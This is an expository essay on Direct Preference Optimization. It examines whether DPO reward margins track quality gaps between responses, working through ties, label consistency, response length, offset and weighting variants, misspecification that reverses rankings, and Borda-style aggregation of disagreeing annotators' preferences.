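If each response had a separate logit and training used both adjacent pairs equally often, the best-over-middle and middle-over-worst margins would stay equal, however far apart the responses were in quality. Language models depart from these conditions in several ways, and each can make one adjacent margin larger than the other. Some reflect the quality of the responses, at least indirectly, while others, such as differences in length, have little to do with it.

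DPO's training pairs record which response is better, but not by how much. This is the basis of the view that DPO learns the order of responses but not the distances between them. If the size of a margin depends on how long training lasted, what the two responses have in common and how many tokens they contain, then a margin of 2 doesn't mean twice the difference in quality that a margin of 1 does, even if every pair is in the right order.

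### Ranks are unevenly spaced

In the translation experiments with 8 samples per sentence, the best, middle and worst translations have ranks 1, 4 and 8, so the middle one is three ranks below the best and four above the worst. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of eight samples is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, the fourth 0.15 above and the eighth 1.42 below. The expected gap is therefore 1.27 standard deviations between the best and the middle, and 1.58 between the middle and the worst.

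The gaps between neighbouring ranks also differ in size. The expected gap is 0.57 standard deviations between ranks 1 and 2, but only 0.31 between ranks 4 and 5.

With more samples, the middle rank gets closer to the true middle. If quality is normally distributed, the expected gaps between ranks 1, 8 and 16 out of 16 are 1.69 and 1.84 standard deviations. A skewed distribution affects the gaps much more. Translation quality may well be skewed, because there is a limit to how good a translation can be and hardly any limit to how bad. If the shortfall from a perfect translation followed an exponential distribution, the expected gaps between ranks 1, 4 and 8 out of 8 would be 0.51 and 2.08 times the mean shortfall, a ratio of about 1 to 4.

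But the labels don't record these gaps, so a gap in quality can change the margin only through something else that affects training. The most important candidate is how consistent the labels are.

### Consistent labels give larger margins

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the best response to the middle one, and 95% prefer the middle one to the worst. The ideal margins under the Bradley–Terry model are then $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ and $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. They add up to a best-over-worst margin of 3.35, which corresponds to 97% agreement. Here the unequal margins are correct, and their sizes contain information about distance in quality, because annotators disagree more about responses that are close in quality.

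That distance is relative to the annotators' noise, however. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a model in which the noise has a different scale $q$ for each prompt. The chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

Doubling all the rewards and the noise leaves this probability unchanged. So a margin of 2.94 could come from a large difference in quality, or from a small difference on a question where annotators rarely make mistakes. Within one prompt, the two adjacent margins share the same $q$, so their ratio is still meaningful in this model, but comparing margins between prompts is less reliable.

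When labels are unanimous, no finite margin minimises the loss. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes the result as overconfidence in the winning response. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so their labels are unanimous by default. Khorasani and colleagues counted 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data, of which 22,112 had only one distinct pair of responses.

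With such data, much of the margin's size depends on how long training lasts. In the separate-logit calculation, a margin takes about seven times as long to reach 4 as to reach 2. The extra 2 comes from more training on the same labels, which adds no new information about quality.

In real networks, the growth of margins is limited because pairs from different prompts share parameters. If similar-looking pairs have conflicting labels, their updates largely cancel, and the margins settle near the log-odds of the label given the features that the model has learned. Consistent labels across similar pairs can thus have the same effect as repeated votes on one pair. Uneven spacing can therefore affect margins even when a deterministic metric such as BLEURT supplies the labels, because a big difference in quality tends to look similar from one sentence to the next, whereas the label on a tiny difference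 may look random.

Some evidence suggests that stronger preferences are also more consistent. HelpSteer3's annotators rated how strongly they preferred a response, from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues held out one annotator's judgment at a time and kept the cases where the remaining annotators all agreed on the winner. The held-out annotator chose the same winner 96.4% of the time when the others had expressed mild preferences, and 100% of the time when they had expressed stronger ones. Both figures are higher than they would be for the whole dataset, because the test kept only cases where the other annotators agreed. The higher agreement for stronger preferences could also reflect either a larger gap between the responses or less noise in the judgments.

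### Margins on clear and tied translations

In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared margins on pairs with very different gaps in quality. This is the Cambridge group that ran the MBR translation experiments, not the group that measured likelihood rankings. They sampled 32 translations of each Chinese sentence from BLOOMZ-mt and scored them with BLEURT against a human translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a "clear" pair. The two non-identical translations with the closest scores formed a "tied" pair, in which the one with the higher score counted as the winner.

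They trained some models on the clear pairs alone and others on both kinds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward margins on new sentences at $\beta = 0.1$. The last two rows show variants of DPO that allow for ties.

| Method | Training pairs | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Clear | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO | Clear and tied | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
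| DPO with Rao–Kupper ties | Clear and tied | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO with Davidson ties | Clear and tied | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

On average, margins are larger when the gap in quality is larger. A model trained with ordinary DPO only on pairs with a clear winner gives new pairs of that kind a mean margin of 8.2 and new ties a mean margin of 0.7. This is evidence against the most extreme version of the view that margins reflect only the order of responses.

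The average margin on tied pairs is near zero only because large positive and negative margins cancel. The standard deviation is 13.2, as large as on clear pairs, and the model usually gives a tied pair a preference probability close to 0 or 1, even though BLEURT scores the two translations almost equally.

The size of a margin also depends on what else is in the training data. Adding tied pairs cut the mean margin on clear pairs from 8.2 to 2.4, although the clear pairs had not changed. The margins did not depend much on $\beta$. With clear pairs only, the mean was 8.2 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 10.0 at $\beta = 1$. But the margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-probability gap relative to the reference model, so the gap had changed by 82 nats on average in the first model and by only 10 in the second.

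If annotators were evenly split on tied pairs, the ideal margin would be zero. (One equation in the paper multiplies the ideal margin by an extra $\beta$, which doesn't follow from the equation before it, but this makes no difference at an even split.) But Chen, Yang and colleagues didn't measure disagreement. Their ties are the pairs with the smallest BLEURT difference, and each has a definite winner in the training data.

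In a run at $\beta = 0.7$, DPO barely increased the margins on the tied pairs it was trained on, even though each pair was labelled with a winner. The loss on these pairs even rose. Because the loss is convex, it can rise while the average margin stays near zero if the individual margins spread out in both directions. The margins probably failed to grow because the labels on near-ties followed no pattern that the model could learn. This supports one of the two explanations for why consecutive pairs did so badly in the earlier translation experiments, which is that there was little consistent order to learn between neighbours.

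The two variants show that training can make small margins more meaningful. The Rao–Kupper model adds a threshold $\alpha$ to Bradley–Terry. An annotator declares a winner only if the difference they perceive exceeds the threshold, so the chance of a win is $\sigma(m - \alpha)$ instead of $\sigma(m)$, and the chance of a tie is the probability left over after both possible wins. Chen, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$, which gives two equally good responses a 50% chance of a tie. The Davidson model gives the same 50%, but makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. In both variants, training on a tied pair pushes its margin towards zero, which ordinary DPO has no mechanism to do.

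Under the Rao–Kupper model with this threshold, a tie is the most likely result when the margin is between about −0.85 and 0.85. After ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, 33% of new tied pairs fell in that range. The share was 62% after ordinary DPO on clear and tied pairs, and 72% after the Rao–Kupper variant.

### Margins on solutions ranked by different judges

Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) changed the source of the labels in *Learning from Saturated Data*, which gives another view of label consistency. They used 2,302 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset that Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, had solved in all eight attempts. Since every solution was correct, they ranked each problem's eight solutions by quality and trained with DPO on the highest-ranked against the lowest. The table gives accuracy in percent on the GSM8K test set.

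| Source of the ranking | Reward margin during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 67.8 |
| The small model as its own judge | Stays near zero | 69.3 |
| Inverse entropy | Reaches the highest value | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, a larger model, as judge | Grows more steadily | 75.5 |

Inverse entropy ranks solutions by how certain the model was of each token it wrote. These labels come from the model's own probabilities, so they are probably easy for it to learn, which would explain the large margin. The larger judge's labels gave a smaller margin but more than twice the improvement in accuracy.

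The small model was a poor judge, and its rankings had an average rank correlation of −0.20 with the larger model's. The flat margin near zero suggests that the small model's choices followed no pattern that DPO could learn. Poor judgment alone doesn't explain it, because labels that are consistently wrong can also produce large margins.

Margin growth thus indicates how learnable the labels are, which depends only partly on whether they are correct. The exact heights of these curves deserve little weight. Hiss and colleagues tried several settings for each method, with values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5, and reported the best, so part of the difference between the curves may come from the settings.

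In a second, simpler experiment, they trained on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution to difficult arithmetic problems, chosen either at random or with the small model as judge. Margins grew throughout both runs. With random pairs, accuracy stopped improving halfway through and ended at 29.6%. With judged pairs, it improved for longer and ended at 34.9%.

### Responses that share features

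Gradient entanglement makes two responses with much in common hard to pull apart. An extreme example makes the effect on adjacent margins clear. Suppose the model can change its rewards only through one feature, such as how much of the source text a translation preserves. The feature's value is 1 in the best response, 0.8 in the middle one and 0 in the worst. Each implicit reward is then the feature's value times some strength $s$, up to a constant shared by all three responses, and the adjacent margins are

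$$\hat r_{\text{best}} - \hat r_{\text{middle}} = 0.2\,s, \qquad \hat r_{\text{middle}} - \hat r_{\text{worst}} = 0.8\,s.$$

Training can change $s$ but not the ratio of the margins, which stays at 1 to 4 throughout. In the general equations for three responses that share a network, this is the case where all three gradients point in the same direction.

The ratio of the two margins stays at 1 to 4 whatever annotators prefer. Suppose that 95% prefer the best response to the middle one, perhaps because the missing fifth of the source text contains the only important fact, and only 60% prefer the middle response to the worst. The ideal margins are then 2.94 and 0.41, but the model can't produce both because their ratio is fixed. If the two pairs are equally common, the total loss is lowest when $s$ is about 1.06, which gives margins of 0.21 and 0.84. The model ranks the three responses correctly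 but gives the larger margin to the pair on which annotators' preference is weaker.

A real model has a vast number of features and could learn one for the missing fact, but only from a limited number of pairs. Early in training it will rely on whatever separates most winners from most losers. Competing translations of a sentence often share nearly all their words, and if the worst one differs most from the other two, this reliance would widen the middle-over-worst margin in addition to any effect of quality.

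### Longer responses

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too. If training raises the log-probability of every token in the winner by 0.02 and lowers that of every token in the loser by the same amount, then at $\beta = 0.1$ two responses of 100 tokens each get a margin of 0.4. Two responses of 300 tokens each get a margin of 1.2, even though the preference per token is the same.

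Unequal lengths within a set of three can distort the gaps more. During DPO, the implicit rewards of all three responses often fall. If every token's log-probability fell by 0.02 and β were 0.1, a best and a worst response of 100 tokens would each have a reward of −0.2, while a middle response of 300 tokens would have −0.6. Length alone would add 0.4 to the best-over-middle margin and subtract 0.4 from the middle-over-worst margin.

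Khorasani and colleagues prove that variation in response length can also look like uncertainty about preferences. Their method estimates a noise scale for each prompt by comparing margins with target values. In one of their examples, responses to one prompt have either 6 or 12 tokens, and responses to another have either 7 or 10. The average is 8 for both, and every pair exactly meets its target when measured per token. Over whole responses, however, the margins range from 0.75 to 1.5 times the target for the first prompt, but only from 0.875 to 1.25 times for the second. The method therefore estimates a larger noise scale for the first prompt, although its preferences are no less certain. Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response removes the difference.

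This constructed case assumes that the two responses in each pair have equal lengths. It proves that the distortion can happen but doesn't show how large it is in real data. The paper's experiments offer indirect evidence that it matters, since the estimated noise scale helped the larger model much more after a correction for length.

### Whether margins track score gaps

All these influences act at once in a real model, so the direct test is to compare reward margins with known differences in quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* tests Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored every response. For each test pair, it compares the reward margin with the difference in scores.

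The table gives two correlations between score gaps and margins. Pearson correlation measures how close the relation is to a straight line, and Spearman measures only whether larger gaps tend to go with larger margins. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in the right order. The figures are averages over six training runs.

| Training method | Pearson | Spearman | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.294 | 0.300 | 71.2 |
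| Fixed margin of 1 in the loss | 0.293 | 0.298 | 71.2 |
| Score gap as a margin in the loss | 0.343 | 0.345 | 71.9 |
| Score gap as a weight on the loss | 0.338 | 0.345 | 72.1 |
| Preference over preferences, iterative | 0.245 | 0.366 | 80.0 |
| Preference over preferences, random | 0.364 | 0.369 | 71.1 |

Ordinary DPO orders 71% of the pairs correctly, but a linear function of its margins would explain less than 9% of the variance in the score gaps ($0.294^2 \approx 0.086$). Using the true score gap in the loss raises this to only about 12%.

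The scores are noisy, and noise lowers the correlation, so margins may track real differences in quality somewhat better than the correlation indicates. Still, a reader who sees that one margin is twice another learns very little about the corresponding scores.

The last two rows come from a new kind of label. Annotators see two preference pairs and say which preference is stronger. The loss then requires the stronger pair's margin $m_s$ to exceed the weaker pair's margin $m_w$:

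$$-\log\sigma\big(m_s - m_w\big).$$

Training treats $m_w$ as a fixed number because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, the method also limits $m_w$ to a set range and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

In the iterative version, each preference is used in turn as the stronger one and paired with two weaker ones. In the random version, preferences are paired at random, so strong preferences are more often the stronger of the pair. The labels for this experiment came from UltraFeedback's scores.

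The iterative version is the clearest example of a model ordering responses well without accurately capturing the size of the gaps between them. It has by far the best accuracy in the table but the lowest Pearson correlation. Its Spearman correlation is higher than ordinary DPO's, so it has learned something about which gaps are larger, but on a distorted scale. According to the paper, it gets more of the weak preferences right at the expense of the strong ones.

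With less data, the correlation with score gaps almost disappears. After training on 5,000 preferences, ordinary DPO had a Pearson correlation of 0.117 and an accuracy of 62.8%. The random version, which this time used labels from GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.141 and 63.0%.

### Adding the gap to the loss

If pairs don't contain distances, an obvious remedy is to supply them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed a version of DPO called ODPO, which subtracts an offset $\Delta$ from the reward margin $m$:

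$$-\log\sigma(m - \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(x,y_w) - \text{score}(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha = 0$, this is ordinary DPO. (AMaPO also uses a different target for each pair, but takes it from the model's own scores in the current batch.)

The formula comes from treating Bradley–Terry as a model of noisy rewards. If each response's reward has Gumbel noise, the winner's noisy reward exceeds the loser's with probability $\sigma(m)$, and exceeds it by more than $\Delta$ with probability $\sigma(m - \Delta)$. ODPO maximises the second probability.

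Offsets control the difference between margins. They don't fix a margin at its offset $\Delta$, because the loss keeps falling as the margin grows beyond it. In the separate-logit calculation, let the two adjacent pairs have offsets $\Delta_a$ and $\Delta_b$. The gradient weights then depend on $a - \Delta_a$ and $b - \Delta_b$, and training brings these shifted margins together, just as it kept $a$ and $b$ together before. The difference $a - b$ therefore approaches $\Delta_a - \Delta_b$. With offsets of 0.5 and 2, the margins end up 1.5 apart, but both keep growing and their ratio approaches 1, so a margin twice as large still doesn't mean twice the distance.

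Amini and colleagues compared ODPO with DPO on generating positive film reviews and making text less toxic. They plotted each trained model by its average reward and its KL divergence from the original model, then looked at the models that no other model beat on both. In the sentiment task, ODPO produced all of these with 5,000 training pairs, 66% with 7,500 and all with 10,000. In the toxicity task, it produced all of them with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. Offsets therefore seem to help, but these are favourable conditions. In the sentiment task, the classifier that supplied the offsets also graded the results.

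Rho's method, MADPO, uses estimated gaps in almost the opposite way. It first trains a separate reward model, then uses that model's estimate $h$ of the gap between winner and loser to weight the pair's DPO loss:

$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}.$$

The factor $c$ is above 1 for gaps smaller than a threshold $\tau$ and below 1 for larger ones. If the reward model strongly disagrees with the label ($h \le -\tau$), the weight is set to 1, because the formula could otherwise give a mislabeled pair a very large weight.

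Suppose that a pair's true gap is $h$ and that annotators label it many times, choosing the better response with probability $\sigma(h)$ and the worse one with probability $\sigma(-h)$. For a small gap, the weights change these probabilities to $\sigma(ch)$ and $\sigma(-ch)$, so the ideal margin changes from $h$ to $ch$. With $c = 1.5$, a gap of 0.5 becomes a margin of 0.75. Under these assumptions, ordinary DPO's margins would be proportional to the true gaps, while MADPO is designed to stretch the small ones.

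The corresponding compression of large gaps is much weaker than Rho's description suggests. When the gap is above $\tau$, the occasional reversed label keeps its full weight of 1, so the ideal margin is $h + \log w(h)$. Because $w$ is at least one half for a positive gap, the reduction is always less than 0.7. With $h = 4$ and $c = 0.25$, the ideal margin falls to 3.7, not to 1. This fits the paper's finding that amplifying small gaps accounts for most of the improvement.

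MADPO's net win rate on summarising Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model was about 5 percentage points higher than that of its closest competitor, β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for each batch. The lead was 11.3 points at a high sampling temperature.

ODPO requires larger margins on pairs with larger gaps, while MADPO puts relatively more weight on pairs with small gaps. Both papers report improvements over DPO, but it is hard to attribute both results to margins that match the gaps better. The tasks, models and baselines differ, so each method may have corrected some other weakness of DPO in its own setting.

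### Allowing for uncertainty and length

Khorasani and colleagues combine an offset with the noise scale $q$. Annotators' strength ratings $k$, from 1 to 3, supply the offset, and the main version of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{m - \tau k}{q(x)}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is now a constant that converts ratings into units of reward. A larger $q$ leaves the target $\tau k$ where it was but makes the loss less sensitive to missing it. In an alternative version, only $m$ is divided by $q$, so an uncertain prompt needs a larger margin to meet the same rating.

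Estimating $q$ is difficult with one pair per prompt. The method splits the prompts into five groups and trains five preliminary models, each on four of the groups. It measures each pair's margin with the model that wasn't trained on that pair's prompt. A small network then learns to predict $q$ from features of the prompt, with predictions limited to between 0.5 and 2. This network stays fixed while the final model trains.

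The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each method's responses beat those of ordinary DPO, according to a reward model. All methods start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and train on HelpSteer3. The two columns cover separate sets of test prompts.

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | 55.5 | 52.8 |
| Strength margins | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Strength margins and noise scale | 59.4 | 55.8 |
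| Strength margins and length normalisation | 62.0 | 56.6 |
| Strength margins, noise scale and length normalisation | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| SimPO | 61.0 | 58.9 |

Strength margins alone help little. On the 800 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for ODPO includes 50%, so there is no clear gain over DPO. The interval for plain strength margins starts at 51.4%, just above 50%. SimPO, which uses neither strength ratings nor a reference model, does better than both.

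The noise scale adds about one point without length normalisation and 6 to 9 points with it, as one would expect if length had been distorting the estimated scale. But the smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct fits this explanation less well, because adding the noise scale without length normalisation already raised its win rate on the 800 prompts from 50.6% to 55.9%.

On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6%, compared with 17.8% for the version without the noise scale, 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. These results are promising, but they come from a single training seed, and Khorasani and colleagues didn't fully retune the competing methods. β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts, and its responses were more than twice as long, so its settings were probably unsuitable.

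Strength ratings have a further limitation when there are three responses. The reward margin between best and worst must equal the sum of the best-middle and middle-worst margins, but an annotator's ratings may not add up this way. If an annotator rates best over middle as 2 and middle over worst as 2, best over worst would need a 4, but the scale stops at 3, so no set of rewards can match all three ratings exactly.

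Khorasani and colleagues prove that this inconsistency can be useful. In their model, known offsets determine a prompt's noise scale only if they can't be produced by giving each response one number and taking differences. Ratings of 2, 2 and 3 meet this condition, but 1, 1 and 2 don't. However, the theorem needs the exact value inside $\sigma$ for each comparison, which labels don't supply, and suitable comparisons are very rare in real datasets. Excluding responses paired with themselves, only 12 prompts in HelpSteer3 and none in HelpSteer2 meet the condition. Current preference data are therefore a poor basis for calibrating the distances between best, middle and worst.

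### Whether a ranking needs distances

Sun and Shen argue, correctly, that a ranking doesn't need distances. The iterative version of preference-over-preference training ordered 80% of pairs correctly, even though its margins were poor linear predictors of the score gaps. Unequal or badly scaled margins therefore don't count against DPO if the question is only whether it has learned a ranking.

A DPO reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, so increasing a margin by $\delta$ multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the other by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, increasing the margin by 1 multiplies these odds by about 22,000. A separate reward model's scores can be rescaled without changing the ranking, but increasing a DPO model's margins also changes the text it generates.

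The generation results in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* suggest that it matters how well margins follow score gaps. In the runs with labels from UltraFeedback's scores, the iterative version beat ordinary DPO in 57.8% of comparisons, according to a reward model. The random version won 62.4%, although its accuracy was 9 points lower. Using the true score gap as a margin in the loss gave 61.3%. The two methods with the higher win rates also had margins that followed the score gaps more linearly, but that doesn't prove that the better margins caused the better text. The paper's explanation is that the iterative version overfits to weak and noisy preferences, which could harm both the margins and the text.

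Larger margins don't necessarily mean better text either. The tie-aware translation models of Chen, Yang and colleagues matched the translation quality of ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs and stayed closer to the reference model. Their mean margins on clear pairs were 2.8 to 4.9, compared with 8.2 to 10.0 for ordinary DPO.

The size of a margin also matters for the ranking itself if responses can tie, because a margin near zero then has to mean that two responses are about equally good. After ordinary DPO on pairs with a clear winner, two-thirds of the tied translation pairs had margins large enough to rank one translation above the other.

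## When the learned order is wrong or fails on new responses

DPO can rank responses correctly even if its margins are badly scaled. It can also learn the wrong ranking if the model isn't flexible enough to represent the true rewards, even with unlimited data and consistent annotators.

### One parameter for three responses

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives an example with three responses. The true rewards are 2 for the best response, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst, and annotators choose between them as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. The trained model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\theta}$ for the best response, $e^{\theta}$ for the middle one and 1 for the worst.

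If we write $s$ for $\beta\theta$, the implicit rewards of the best, middle and worst responses are $-s$, $s$ and 0, up to a shared constant. The worst response's reward is always halfway between the other two, so no value of $s$ gives the true order. From highest reward to lowest, the order is best, worst, middle if $s$ is negative, and middle, worst, best if $s$ is positive.

The frequency of each pair in the data determines which of the two orders DPO learns. At the start of training, $s$ is zero and the model gives every preference a probability of 50%. Each pair pushes $s$ by the difference between the annotators' preference and 50%, times the rate at which the pair's margin changes with $s$. For example, 73.1% of annotators prefer the best response to the middle one, and the margin between them is $-2s$, so each such pair contributes $-2 \times 0.231 = -0.462$.

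| Comparison | True margin | Model's margin | Push per pair | Total for 5, 5 and 50 pairs | Total for 10, 10 and 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best over middle | 1 | $-2s$ | −0.462 | −2.3 | −4.6 |
| Best over worst | 2 | $-s$ | −0.381 | −1.9 | −3.8 |
| Middle over worst | 1 | $s$ | +0.231 | +11.6 | +2.3 |
| Sum | | | | +7.3 | −6.1 |

The loss is convex in $s$, so its minimum is on the side of zero toward which $s$ first moves. With 50 middle–worst pairs, $s$ becomes positive and the model ranks the middle response first and the best one last, whereas with equal counts $s$ becomes negative and the best response comes first. If the other two comparisons are equally common, the reversal happens once middle–worst pairs are more than about 3.6 times as common as either.

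The table below gives the published results, which match $\beta = 1$. The last column is the average true reward of the responses the model would write.

| Method and pair counts | $\theta$ | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10, 10 and 10 | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
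| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

In the unbalanced case, DPO makes the model worse than the reference. This wrong order is at the minimum of the loss, so more training can't fix it, whereas the reversal in the separate-logit calculation is temporary.

### How AuxDPO changes the result

AuxDPO, the remedy in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator*, adds a trainable offset $\delta(y)$ to each response's implicit reward inside the loss. Unrestricted offsets could fit the preferences alone and leave the model as it was. AuxDPO therefore limits them to changes in reward that would not alter the model RLHF chooses, at least to a first approximation. For a single prompt, the condition is

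$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) = 0.$$

In the example, the gradients are −1 for the best response, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst, so the best and middle responses must have the same offset. An offset of 1.5 for both, with $s = -0.5$, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which match the true rewards. Every pair's loss is then at its minimum, so the pair counts no longer matter.

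The paper describes AuxDPO as keeping the correct order, but this holds only for the scores with offsets included. The offsets play no part when the model writes. Without them, the implicit rewards are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which still puts the worst response above the middle one. AuxDPO restores the best response to first place, and no method could do more with this one-parameter model. (The derivation also assumes a large $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the exact RLHF solution is about $\theta = -1.0$, twice as far from the reference.)

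### Tests of AuxDPO on language models

For language models, AuxDPO trains one offset for every response in the dataset and replaces the exact condition with a penalty. The next table shows percentage changes in accuracy from the starting model, for models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on two other datasets. RewardBench 2 contains preferred and rejected responses. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions, and each question becomes a pair with the correct answer as the winner and a wrong one as the loser.

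| Model | MMLU-Pro, DPO | MMLU-Pro, AuxDPO | RewardBench 2, DPO | RewardBench 2, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.3 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.3 | 22.2 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO also did better than DPO in all six comparisons where the training and test pairs came from the same dataset. These gains support the small example only indirectly. Accuracy here means likelihood ranking accuracy, which doesn't measure whether DPO's implicit rewards were in the wrong order. None of the tests varied how often different pairs appeared, the cause of the reversal in the example.

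One experiment matches the theory's setting more closely by training only some of the model's layers, which limits the rewards it can represent. AuxDPO had a clear advantage in the most restricted settings, as the theory predicts. It also had a large advantage when all parameters were trainable, where a poor fit should matter less, so AuxDPO's offsets may also help in another way, such as by absorbing noisy labels. The example proves that DPO can reverse an order even with perfect data, but it is unknown how often this happens in large models.

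### Margins for majority and minority opinions

When annotators disagree, one ranking cannot satisfy them all. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *No Preference Left Behind*, using survey questions about global issues. They had GPT-3.5 write responses expressing each possible opinion, then built preference pairs in which each opinion was preferred in proportion to the share of people in a given country who held it. They chose the rejected opinion at random.

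One study trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B with DPO and tracked reward margins separately for test pairs in which the most common opinion was preferred and pairs in which the least common one was. During training, the margins rose for the most common opinion but stayed negative and kept falling for the least common one.

Successful training should produce negative margins on these data, although Yao and colleagues interpret them as DPO failing on minority preferences. Suppose 60% of people hold opinion A and 10% hold opinion B. If the losing opinions are equally likely to be any of the others, A wins six times as often as B in pairs containing both, so the ideal margin of A over B is $\log 6 = 1.79$. When B wins a test pair against A, the margin is measured in the opposite direction, so its ideal value is −1.79 and the two margins can't both be positive.

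At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.79 multiplies the odds of generating A rather than B by $e^{17.9}$, or about 60 million. Even if the reference model expressed the two opinions in the right proportions, the perfectly trained model would almost never express the minority one. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that the gap between the model's distribution of opinions and the real one widened during DPO training.

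The same paper proposes GDPO, which makes the model state an opinion before it writes the response. One part of the loss matches the stated opinions to the survey, and the other applies DPO to responses given the opinion. Each preference applies only after the corresponding opinion, so people with different opinions no longer contradict each other in the data. GDPO narrowed the gap during training on both the survey questions and a set of film reviews.

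### Why pooled preferences give a Borda order

With three options, pooling annotators' preferences can also produce an order that conflicts with their average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which three groups of equal size judge a short, a medium and a long summary. Within each group, preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
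|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, yet DPO ranks it first. Groups A and C each prefer it to the short summary 73% of the time and group B does so 5% of the time, for an average of 50.3%. By symmetry, the medium summary also beats the long one 50.3% of the time, and the short and long summaries tie.

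Group B prefers the short summary to the medium one by 3 units of reward, while groups A and C each prefer the medium one by 1 unit. But a preference probability can't go below zero, so B's strong preference moves its probability only 45 percentage points from an even split. The mild preferences of A and C move theirs by 23 points each, for a slightly larger total of 46.

The order that DPO learns is the Borda order because of how its loss reaches a minimum. Suppose that each response can have any reward, and that annotators compare responses drawn independently from a pool in which response $y'$ has frequency $D(y')$. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat r(y)$ to zero gives

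$$\sum_{y'} D(y')\,P(y \succ y') = \sum_{y'} D(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y')\big).$$

The left side is the Borda count of $y$, the chance that $y$ beats a random response from the pool. The right side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher implicit reward. If all three summaries in the example are equally common in the pool, the Borda count is 50.2% for the medium summary and 49.9% for each of the others.

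If all annotators share the same reward, the Borda order matches the reward order for any pool that includes all the responses. If they disagree, changing the pool can change the order. In another example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, one group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response beats the first 50.2% of the time, but the first beats the third more often (57.5%) than the second does (52.0%). If the first two are equally common, raising the third response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% moves the first above the second in the Borda order.

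The same can happen with real opinions. The paper estimates rewards from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people whether they would consider an electric vehicle. The answer that the Borda count ranks first is only the second or third choice of each political group, and a modest change in the pool puts a different answer first.

Whether the Borda order is wrong depends on the goal. The medium summary beats each alternative by a small majority, so majority rule would also choose it. The average reward gives more weight to people with strong preferences, and the paper argues that it is the natural goal for a model serving everyone. However, the paper proves that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons. A separately trained reward model has the same limitation, so DPO's derivation isn't the cause.

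### Accuracy on unfamiliar responses

DPO may learn the right order for its training pairs and still rank new responses incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Their early results suggested that models trained with DPO generalised about as well as those trained with reinforcement learning.

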